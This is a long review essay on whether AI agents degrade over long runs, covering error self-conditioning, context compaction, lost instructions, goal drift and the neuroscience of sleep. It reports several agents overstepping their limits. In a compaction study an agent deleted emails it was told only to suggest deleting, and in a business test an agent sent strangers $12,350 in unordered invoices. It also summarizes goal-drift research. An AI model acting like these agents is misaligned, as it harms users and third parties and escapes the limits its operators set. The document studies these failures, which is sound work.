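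Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent therefore does almost as well on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, which makes the hazard look low over that range, regardless of what happens within a run.

The human figure of 0.37 has a similar problem, because it pools people of different abilities. The weaker testers tend to fail early, leaving the stronger ones to attempt the rest. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 could come from this pooling, though people may also be better than agents at noticing and correcting their mistakes on long tasks, as Ord suspects.

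### What happens within a single run

To find out whether an agent declines, researchers have to follow it through one run in which every step is equally hard. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

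Some of this happens because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't lower later scores just because it was carried forward. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, which means the models were getting worse at addition.

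To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a long series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

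This is quite unlike human fatigue, because the models at turn 100 had not done the previous 99 sums. The researchers had supplied the answers. The models performed badly at once when the history contained wrong answers, but performed well when given a correct history of the same length. A rested accountant might likewise be misled by mistakes in a ledger someone else had kept.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which write out their working before they answer, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reasoning models get extra training that rewards correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. Removing the earlier history also helped models without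 reasoning, which supports the second reason. Telling these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 added 432. Self-conditioning may therefore be mainly a weakness of older models, though only one family of reasoning models was tested with the rewritten history.

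A later study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), reports a decline in a wider range of tasks. It tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, including keeping account balances, editing a short string of letters, and following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the hidden chain, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with two or four links, 20% of the time with eight, and 7% with sixteen.

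Agents in late 2026 probably do better than these numbers suggest, because most of the nine models date from 2024. The numbers may also overstate how much even those models declined, because a mistake in Mittal's tasks usually persists. An agent that records the wrong balance at step 5 may still have the wrong balance at step 25, even if it makes no other mistakes. If an agent had a constant 2% chance of a new mistake at each step and never recovered from one, its average accuracy over 30 steps would be about 90% in the first ten and 60% in the last ten. This would look like fatigue, although the chance of a new mistake stayed the same throughout. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each addition separately.

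Mittal also tested whether long transcripts caused the decline. In one version of the tasks, the agent saw only a shortened history and the current state of the task. This should have helped if transcript length were the cause, but success fell faster as the number of steps grew. In another version, the agent received all the instructions in a single message, and success fell about as fast as in the normal version. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps matters more than the length of the text. This fits the idea that each step is another chance to make a mistake. The result with shortened histories also suggests that cutting an agent's history can remove information it needs.

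### A 196-step calculation

An agent can also complete a long series of exact steps without a mistake. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a piece of text into a 32-character code called a digest. The calculation runs for 64 rounds, and a mistake in any of them makes the digest wrong. The model used simple tools for the arithmetic, but it had to call them in the right order, 196 times in all, and copy four large numbers correctly from each round to the next.

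An agent that is 99% reliable on each call would get all 196 calls right only 14% of the time. With one provider's servers, gpt-oss-120b returned the right digest in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one (62%), which implies about 99.75% reliability per call. Another 71 runs with that provider produced no digest. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied reliability to about 99.2%. These figures are probably too low, since some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers cut short.

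The timing of the failures does not look like fatigue. Nearly half of the runs without a digest stopped within the first 24 calls, when fatigue should have been lowest. Seven of the longer runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, which none of the successful runs did. A tired person loses their place at unpredictable points, so this repeated mistake probably has to do with how the model handles the pattern of rounds.

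The most important factor was whether the software kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context. With the reasoning removed, the same model on the same input usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. The run also collapsed when Pai and Xian moved the identical text from the reasoning channel to the model's visible replies. The Qwen3 models in the earlier experiment did well with their old reasoning deleted, so the right amount of history to keep seems to depend on the model and its training.

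### Whether an agent's decline counts as fatigue

The decline in these experiments comes from the text in the context window, so it is not fatigue in the strict sense. If an operator copied the transcript of an agent that had run for twenty hours into a new session of the same model, the new session would be just as prone to error as the old one, even though it had done no work.

An agent can also do worse late in a job because the job has become harder. After twenty hours of programming, there may be thousands of lines of code, some of them badly written, and a fresh agent or a rested programmer would have trouble with them too. A fair test for fatigue would be to give a fresh agent the same half-finished project and compare its work with the original agent's.

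Space in the context window is probably the closest thing an agent has to a resource that runs down. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models became less accurate after a long history, even when it contained no errors. But an operator can inspect the context and edit it to keep only the useful parts, which nobody can do with a tired employee's memory of the last six hours.

A half-hour break, which worked for Mackworth's volunteers, does nothing for an agent. The operator can instead start a fresh session every half hour, and each one will perform as well as the first. This completely solves the problem for watching a dial, because each session needs no information from the one before. A programming job that runs for days is harder to divide this way, because each new session needs some of the information the previous one gathered.

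## Drift and resets in runs lasting days

An agent that works for days accumulates more text than its context window can hold, so the software running it has to discard some. How well the agent works on the second day depends largely on what the software kept.

### What happens when the window fills

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction, the usual procedure for coding agents. When the transcript reaches a token threshold, typically 90–95% of the context window, the software prompts the model to summarize its work so far. It then deletes the transcript and opens a fresh context containing the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The agent loses whatever the model left out of the summary, which can include the reasons for its earlier decisions. On a long job this happens repeatedly,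 and each new summary is partly a summary of the previous one.

Trimming deletes old text without rewriting it. In one version that Salle and colleagues tested, the software keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces older output with a short placeholder. The agent can still see that it opened a file, but it has to reopen the file to see what was in it.

An agent can also fill its context window more slowly by giving parts of the job to subagents, which work in their own contexts and send back short reports. The main agent never sees the details left out of those reports. Schillace, a programmer writing on a Microsoft blog, describes a coding run that lasted 38 hours without his involvement. The main agent only gave directions and started 440 subagents, about one every five minutes.

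After a reset, the agent has only what is in its saved files. Osmani describes a simple version of this setup called the Ralph loop, in which a short script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a new prompt around it, and repeats.

Losing this much text does little harm to benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues had agents replicate machine-learning papers, rebuild programs from scratch and train small language models, and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted regularly, had scores that hardly depended on the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored only 0.38 on replicating papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.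 The samples were small (three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting), so the study could have missed modest effects.

The researchers say these tasks suit compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved in files on disk, so an agent that has lost the details can reread the files.

### Rules that drop out of summaries

Some information exists only in the transcript. To prevent cheating, the first message in the program-rebuilding task barred the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or submitting something derived from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

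Most of the loss therefore came early. If every compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules, ten compactions would have left an average of 0.05 rules, but about one survived. Once a rule is in one summary, it may be easy to copy into the next. Alternatively, some models may preserve rules well and others badly, since Salle and colleagues found large differences between models. In real sessions between programmers and agents, they also found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

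In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing an instruction changes what an agent does. They were following up the reported incident in which Summer Yue's agent deleted her email. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user's next message only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

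The instruction remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In the paper's example session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Repeating the instruction may not be enough when the summary misstates the task.

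Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models were small open ones, so this probably understates what the best models can do. However, GPT-5.4-mini's retention ranged from 98% to about 7% depending on the kind of conversation. In one set of transcripts, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the transcripts grew.

Wang and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which a separate step extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the constraints without changing the model. Ordinary compaction prompts ask for goals, progress and next steps, so it's not very surprising that the resulting summaries lose a sentence about what not to do.

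An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the deletion of safety rules by compaction from the tendency of models to follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. A bigger context window would make deletion rarer, but it could also make models less likely to follow a rule, because the rule would sit among more text.

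### Searches that end too early

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how agents fail before their context window is full. The researchers gave four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5) questions that take many searches to answer. The questions came from three benchmarks: BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. The models had windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and up to 100 turns per question, and the researchers repeated most experiments five times.

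As the transcripts grew, accuracy dropped sharply. Early mistakes were mostly confident wrong answers. Later, agents increasingly said that they could not find the answer, or gave a wrong one while admitting in their reasoning that they had not confirmed it. The paper calls both inconclusive search failures. On BrowseComp, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's attempts and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended this way, long before the context window was full. These failures were also common among the failed attempts at questions that the same model usually answered correctly, so the agents were often stopping too early on questions they could answer.

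Xia and colleagues then told agents that had stopped to keep searching, up to twice per question. The failure rate on BrowseComp fell by only 0.4 percentage points for each of the two models they tested. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, recovered for a while after a telephone call urging them to try harder. The agents' problem seems to lie in the transcript, which encouragement doesn't remove. When the researchers labeled each step by whether the agent made progress, they found more inconclusive failures in transcripts with a larger share of fruitless steps, even among transcripts of similar length. Hard questions produce both fruitless steps and failures, so this correlation alone doesn't show that fruitless steps cause failures.

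Changing the context is a better test, and it had a large effect. The study compared seven methods of compaction, trimming and delegation to subagents. The table gives some of the BrowseComp results, with compaction at 32,000 tokens.

| Model and method | Correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | No answer | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, full transcript | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
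| Qwen3.5, compaction | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5, subagents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |
| GLM-4.7, full transcript | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 27.7 |
| GLM-4.7, compaction | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7, subagents | 44.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% | 65.8 |

With subagents, Qwen3.5's rate of inconclusive failures fell by 47 points. Correct answers rose by 19 points, and attempts that hit a limit without answering rose by 30. So the agents mostly kept searching instead of giving up, and some of the extra searching led to correct answers. They made 2.6 times as many tool calls, and some of the unfinished searches might have succeeded with more than 100 turns.

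Gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, and the best method depended on the model. On average across all three benchmarks, subagents were the best of the seven methods for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7, though still better than keeping the full transcript. Xia and colleagues tested the methods only on search, and they used only open models because closed ones usually hide their reasoning.

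Several short attempts can also replace a long one. The researchers ran eight separate attempts per question with no context management, discarded those that ended unsure or without an answer, and took the most common remaining answer. This raised Qwen3.5 to 62.3% on BrowseComp, using about three times as many tool calls as a single run with subagents. At equal numbers of tool calls, managing the context did better on BrowseComp, but repeated fresh attempts did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often.

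### Whether late hours still bring progress

Research agents may attempt the same problem a hundred times and receive a score after each attempt. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied such runs with three models, on machine-learning competitions and on speeding up code for graphics chips. In the competitions, scores rose by an average of 41.6 points in the first half of the run and 2.9 in the second, on a scale where 100 is the threshold for a gold medal. The code became 65.2% faster in the first half and a further 7.4% faster in the second.

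This does not mean the agents got worse, because easy improvements come first and the strongest model was already scoring above 90 in the competitions, which left little to gain. But the study also found that the way an agent handles its old attempts affects its late progress. It compared discarding the oldest attempts, merging them into a running summary, and keeping a short record of each attempt that the agent could expand when needed. In the first tenth of the run, the method made almost no difference, and about 35% of attempts set a new best score. After that, the rate was 12.0% with separate records, 10.2% with discarding and 9.7% with the running summary.

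The summary used as little space as the separate records, but it merged many experiments. With separate records, the agent could see an average of 42 earlier attempts, compared with about six when the software kept only recent ones in full. A researcher deciding what to try next needs to know which ideas failed, and a summary of limited length has less room for each idea as attempts accumulate. Tam and colleagues did not test interactive coding agents such as Claude Code, and they limited context to 32,000 tokens, so agents with much larger windows should run into this problem later.

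In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran agents for longer, without a task. They put thirteen agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours, told them to be curious and gave them files to use as memory. The agents built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Every hour, the software ended the agent's session and restored the island to its original state, but kept the files.

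An appendix explains that compaction alone was not enough. After a few hours, agents became less active and often fell into idling loops, and resetting the session every hour helped. The researchers observed this while setting up the experiment and do not report a controlled comparison of runs with and without resets. An agent with no task also has less reason to keep working than one with a half-finished program. Cloos and colleagues expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long runs.

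Some hours were less inventive than others despite the resets. One agent spent the second half of its run laying out a different ground pattern each hour, such as stars, octagons and constellations. The saved files could also preserve mistakes. The same agent had recorded as fact that the island's rock could not be placed, and only later discovered, by trying at a greater height, that it could. After the thirty hours, the researchers gave experienced agents and newcomers four tasks, such as building the tallest tower they could. Experienced agents generally did better, and deleting a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance further, so somebody or something also has to correct the notes.

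### Agents left to run a business

Running a business is a good test of continuous operation because there is always more to do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models manage a simulated vending machine over runs of more than 20 million tokens. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed, for instance when it misread a delivery schedule and then spiraled into unrelated complaints. The failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up, so a full context window was probably not the main cause.

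Those models were from early 2025. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* summarizes later experience at Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark. Newer models perform better in conversations of thousands of turns, though their performance still declines over time.

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude agents run small real shops in Anthropic's offices. The first agent, in 2025, lost money over about a month and at one point claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blazer. In a later phase, staff sometimes found in the morning that the shopkeeping agent and the agent meant to manage it had spent the night discussing eternal transcendence.

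In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the startup Bottleneck Labs gave one agent 24 hours, a computer, $350 and an existing phone app, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent started well, reviewing the company's finances and improving the code. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise, while bot detectors and login errors blocked it. In the last 12 hours it changed the app's price six times and spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid testers to buy the product. It gained five users and no revenue. It also lost three hours when the web browser used up the computer's memory and crashed the machine, which alone reduced availability to 87.5%.

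Bottleneck Labs attributes the late behavior to the approaching deadline. Accumulated failures in the transcript could also have contributed, as they seem to in long searches, but a single run is not enough to separate the two causes. Giving the same business to a fresh agent with only a few hours left would help distinguish them.

The follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven agents running on different models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Almost all of them spent most of the time asleep, meaning that they told the software to wait before running them again. One slept for more than 40 hours straight, which left it fewer than 32 hours to work, not much more than the 24 a person would work in three eight-hour days.

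Pausing can be sensible for an agent that is waiting for a customer to reply, but these agents had almost no customers. Their only revenue was $5 that one of them paid itself. After an email provider blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8, the agent sent strangers $12,350 in invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would deliver the invoices by email. Bottleneck Labs stopped that run and canceled the invoices. Both experiments tested what agents do with open-ended goals and few checks, so they are weaker evidence of how agents would do a well-specified job.

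### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents worked for eleven days on writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents produced 13 million lines of Lean, while people contributed little more than occasional advice about priorities.

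Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps the plan outside any agent's context. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build Prove2Me, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent starting a new session could look up which statements were still open and choose one. Anthropic says this was particularly helpful against memory degradation.

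The run used about six billion output tokens for roughly 30,300 theorems, or about 200,000 per theorem. Many individual proofs would therefore have fit into one session, even though the entire project would have filled a million-token window 6,000 times.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a faulty proof could waste an agent's time but could not mislead the agents who built on its work. But Lean does not flag a false statement before agents try to prove it. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

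Output also rose over time, from about 1,000 theorems a day at first to about 4,000 a day in the last five days. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and 30,300 by the end. Theorems differ in difficulty, and later ones could build on earlier ones, so the increase doesn't show that any single agent got better. But a team that was wearing out would be unlikely to speed up this much.

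Most long projects lack such a complete check. Fortune (2026) reported that agents from the company Cursor ran for a week without human help in January 2026 and built a web browser that the company's chief executive said "kind of works". Software tests catch many mistakes, but no program can certify that a browser does everything its users want. Osmani adds that models tend to overrate their own work, so asking an agent whether it has finished is also a weak check.

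### Drift of aims

Most of the failures described so far are lapses in memory or persistence, but an agent could also remain competent and gradually start working towards something else. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal it was originally given. They gave agents a goal in a simulated trading environment, and either exposed them to competing goals or had them pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the first. They then measured how far each agent's actions departed from those of an agent that had experienced neither.

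All the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more when a long task required them to adapt or when the environment worked against the goal. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Agents became more prone to repeating patterns as the context grew, much as errors in a transcript lead to more errors. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study using the same code, also reports that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

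Drift need not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's predictions moved, turn by turn, from those of a reference model that kept to the goal. The gap usually settled around a stable level, and simple reminders of the goal lowered it. The idea can be written as

*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*d*ₜ + *b*

where *d*ₜ is the drift at turn *t*, *b* is the drift that each turn adds, and *a* is the share of existing drift that each turn corrects. Drift then levels off at *b*/*a*. If each turn adds 1 unit and corrects a tenth of what is there, it settles at 10 units, however long the conversation continues. With no correction at all, it would reach 1,000 units after 1,000 turns.

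Much of the correction presumably comes from the original instructions, which the model rereads at every turn. If compaction removes them, *a* could fall and drift could start growing again. Dongre and colleagues studied conversations much shorter than a run lasting days, so the equilibria they found may not hold across dozens of compactions.

Rath's *Agent Drift* (January 2026) gives figures for how teams of agents degrade over long periods, but these are projections from simulations, not measurements of working agents. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026), Hafez, Nazeri and Wei cite it among studies that show degradation. They propose detecting drift from the messages that pass between an agent and its surroundings, by testing whether each message still influences the reply, but they say they have not yet validated a detector. There is therefore much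 less evidence about drift in agents' aims during runs lasting days than about lost instructions.

### Which resets are workarounds

A reset is a workaround if a better model with the same context window would not need it. The hourly resets on the island are probably workarounds, since a finite window does not force an agent to idle. So are the resets that Anthropic's engineers added for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models may also need less protection from compaction, since early compaction hurt GPT-5.3-Codex but not the newer models with larger windows.

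Workarounds still take time while they are in use. The software on the island prompted each agent to update its notes five minutes before every reset. If an agent used all five minutes, updating notes took up 8% of its time, not counting the time the next session spent reading them.

Other resets happen because the job is too large for the context window. No current window could hold the six billion tokens of the Fermat run, so even a model that used its window perfectly would have had to work from a partial record. Better models can make better choices about what to keep, but they cannot always know which details will matter three days later. A full archive on disk helps only if the agent knows what to look for. When Salle and colleagues saved the entire transcript to a file before each compaction, no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers fell from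 0.38 to about 0.24.

Lost rules are easier to deal with, because nobody has to guess whether they will matter. The software can copy the user's exact words into every new context, which uses a few hundred tokens of a million-token window. It can also enforce the most important rules directly, for example by refusing to delete an email until the user approves the deletion.

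## What sleep does for the brain

A reset discards everything the agent did not save. Sleep also interrupts a person's work, but people wake up with the previous day's memories, perhaps better organized than before. A mind running on a chip could skip any part of sleep that only maintains living cells, but it might still need the part that organizes new learning if it learns the way a brain does.

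### How the brain keeps a day's memories

According to the leading account, active systems consolidation, two parts of the brain store memories of facts and events. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, records new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the folded outer layer, changes more slowly and eventually stores the lasting memory. People with damage to the hippocampus often cannot form new memories of events but still remember their childhoods, which fits this division.

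*Echoes of Pink Noise*, a paper on using sound to improve memory during sleep, describes how sleep strengthens a new memory. The hippocampus and the cortex both record an experience as it happens. During slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates the memory, which gradually strengthens the cortex's version. Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, add that the memory becomes linked to older ones, which can reveal patterns that no single experience showed.

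Replay is easiest to see in rats. As a rat runs along a track, certain cells in its hippocampus fire one after another, each at a particular place. When the rat sleeps, the same cells often fire in the same order, but a sequence that took several seconds on the track takes only a fraction of a second.

Three brain rhythms seem to control the timing of memory replay. The slowest, the slow oscillation, switches large areas of cortex between activity and silence about once a second. When the cortex falls silent, it triggers a spindle in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. A spindle is a short burst of waves at 12 to 16 cycles a second. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* explains that it reaches the cortex just as cells there become active again. The hippocampus tends to produce ripples, at 80 to 120 cycles a second, in the troughs of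 the spindle, and replay happens around these ripples. Spindles may also let calcium into the branches of cortical cells, which would make their connections easier to change, according to *Spindle-locked ripples mediate memory reactivation during human NREM sleep*. If so, the replayed memory reaches the cortex when its connections are easiest to change.

These rhythms could accompany consolidation without causing it, so researchers have tried interfering with them. In *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation*, mice learned to fear a particular chamber. For two hours afterwards, while the mice rested or slept, a computer monitored the hippocampus for ripples. In one group, each large ripple triggered a light that silenced cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. A second group received the light after a delay, so it missed the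 ripples, and a third received none. Silencing the amygdala during ripples impaired the mice's later memory of the chamber.

This is good evidence that what happens during ripples matters for memory, but weaker evidence about sleep, because the two hours included quiet waking. The same is true of *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, in which disrupting ripples during sleep or rest made it harder for four rats to learn new material quickly by fitting it into what they already knew.

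Two other rat experiments suggest that sleep adds something that being awake does not. Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, recorded hippocampal activity in rats for about 12 hours after the rats explored a new maze. Rats kept awake produced ripples at least as often as sleeping rats, but with less replay. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, disrupted ripples in awake rats and found no effect on their memory for places.

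There is also causal evidence from people. Some epilepsy patients have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* reports that using these electrodes to improve coordination between the hippocampus and the front of the cortex during sleep also improved memory.

### Why sleep might weaken connections

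If experience strengthens synapses (the connections between neurons) during the day and replay strengthens them further at night, something has to weaken them again. In *Time to Be SHY?*, Tononi and Cirelli (2012) argue that this is the essential job of sleep. Their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis is that daytime learning strengthens synapses more than it weakens them, and sleep scales them back. They call sleep "the price we pay for plasticity", where plasticity is the brain's ability to change.

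*Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* gives two reasons for scaling back synaptic strength during sleep. First, stronger synapses use more energy, space and supplies. Second, a neuron with too many strong connections responds to almost anything, so it no longer responds selectively to what it has learned.

A made-up example shows why the second problem needs a selective solution. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10. A learned pattern provides 12, but after a day of chance coincidences an irrelevant pattern provides 10, so the neuron now fires for both. Weakening every connection by a fifth would lower the inputs to 9.6 and 8, and the neuron would fire for neither. If sleep instead took 1 from the learned pattern and 3 from the irrelevant one, the inputs would be 11 and 7, and the neuron would again fire only for the learned pattern.

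Replay could provide this selectivity. As Newbury and colleagues describe the hypothesis, the sleeping brain reactivates both new and old information, and the synapses that waking experience activated most strongly and consistently survive while the others weaken. The two accounts therefore both give replay a role, but they disagree on whether it strengthens a memory or only protects it.

Physical evidence suggests that synapses are weaker after sleep. *Roles for Sleep in Neural and Behavioral Plasticity* cites findings that rats have more of one type of receptor at their synapses after being awake than after sleeping. Synapses with more of these receptors are generally stronger. In *Ultrastructural Evidence for Synaptic Scaling Across the Wake/Sleep Cycle*, De Vivo and colleagues (2017) used an electron microscope to measure thousands of mouse synapses. The area of contact was about 18%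 smaller after sleep than after time awake, although the largest synapses did not shrink.

To offset an 18% reduction, synapses would have to grow by about 22% while the animal is awake. If they grew by that much every day and nothing reduced them, they would be four times as large after a week. So something has to reduce them, though this calculation doesn't show that it must be sleep.

The neuroscientist Marcos Frank is the best-known critic of the hypothesis. In *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (2012), he accepts that sleep plays a role in plasticity but calls the mechanisms behind the hypothesis mysterious and its functional significance unknown. Tononi and Cirelli replied that they were proposing a universal function for sleep, which does not depend on any specific mechanism. In *Why I Am Not SHY* (2013), Frank answered that a theory of sleep's function is incomplete without the cellular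 mechanism.

If Tononi and Cirelli are right, any system, biological or digital, that learns mostly by strengthening connections may need to scale them back regularly. But the need could also come from something specific to living synapses, and nobody can rule that out until the mechanism is clear.

### Waste and energy

Brain cells also produce waste, including amyloid-β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. In 2013 Xie and colleagues reported in *Sleep-Dependent Clearance of Brain Metabolites via the Glymphatic System* that sleep helps wash this waste out. In their mice, natural sleep or anesthesia enlarged the spaces between brain cells by about 60%. Dye they put into the cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid around the brain, also traveled further into the tissue.

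Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, reached the opposite conclusion. They point out that the amount of dye in any part of the brain depends on how fast it arrives and how fast it leaves, so a sleeping brain could contain more dye because it drains more slowly. To avoid this problem, they injected a small dye directly into the brains of male mice and measured how much reached the front of the cortex. They calculated how much would have arrived if none had left the brain, and counted the shortfall as clearance. In control mice given only salt water, 70–80% of the dye had been cleared after two to three hours. Clearance was lower in sleeping mice than in mice kept awake, and lower under each of three anesthetics than in the controls.

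This does not settle the question for amyloid-β, since larger molecules may behave differently from a small dye. *Alzheimer's disease as a multilevel pathological network* adds that the two groups used different tracers and injection sites, and that Miao's mice were catching up on lost sleep. Xie's group had also found that injected amyloid-β disappeared faster during sleep, which is harder to explain as slow drainage.

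Later work in mice suggests that norepinephrine, a chemical involved in alertness, might drive the fluid. Hauglund and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine-mediated slow vasomotion drives glymphatic clearance during sleep*, found that norepinephrine levels rise and fall slowly during sleep, in step with the volume of blood in the brain and the movement of cerebrospinal fluid. These linked oscillations were the strongest predictors of clearance. The sleeping pill zolpidem suppressed them and reduced the flow, so even if sleep does clean the brain, drug-induced sleep might clean it less well.

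In their October 2026 review, *Modifiable glymphatic-related brain clearance physiology in humans*, Wrzesień, Pobozy and colleagues found the human evidence for an effect on brain clearance more convincing for sleep than for exercise, breathing or any other intervention they considered. A night without sleep impaired the clearance of a tracer injected into the spinal fluid. In a randomized study of 39 people, blood levels of the brain proteins amyloid-β and tau were higher in the morning after normal sleep than after a sleepless night, as expected if sleep moved more of them out of the brain. However, blood levels also depend on how much protein the brain makes, and in a small pilot study sleep loss seemed to raise amyloid-β production without significantly changing how fast it turned over.

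Faster fluid flow is weaker evidence of waste clearance. *Sleep Alters the Velocity of Physiological Brain Pulsations in Humans* reports that cerebrospinal fluid flows 21% faster through brain tissue during sleep. Wrzesień and colleagues warn against treating such changes as proof that more waste has left the brain. On balance, the human evidence suggests that the brain clears waste better during sleep, but it does not establish that this is why people sleep.

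Sleep may also be linked to how cells get their energy. Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) studied fruit flies in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They pass electrons along a chain to oxygen and use the energy to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. When a cell already has plenty of ATP, the chain backs up, and some electrons escape and form reactive molecules that can damage the cell.

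The small group of neurons that put the fly to sleep are especially prone to this electron leak. They are relatively inactive while the fly is awake, so they use little ATP even though the fly is eating. After a sleepless night, they contained about 20% more ATP than the same neurons in rested flies. A sensor in these neurons detects the chemical traces of escaped electrons and makes the neurons fire more, which sends the fly to sleep.

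Sarnataro and colleagues tested this by changing the balance between electron supply and ATP demand. When they made the mitochondria in these neurons use up electrons without producing ATP, the flies slept less. When they added a light-driven pump that helped make ATP without electrons from food, the flies slept more.

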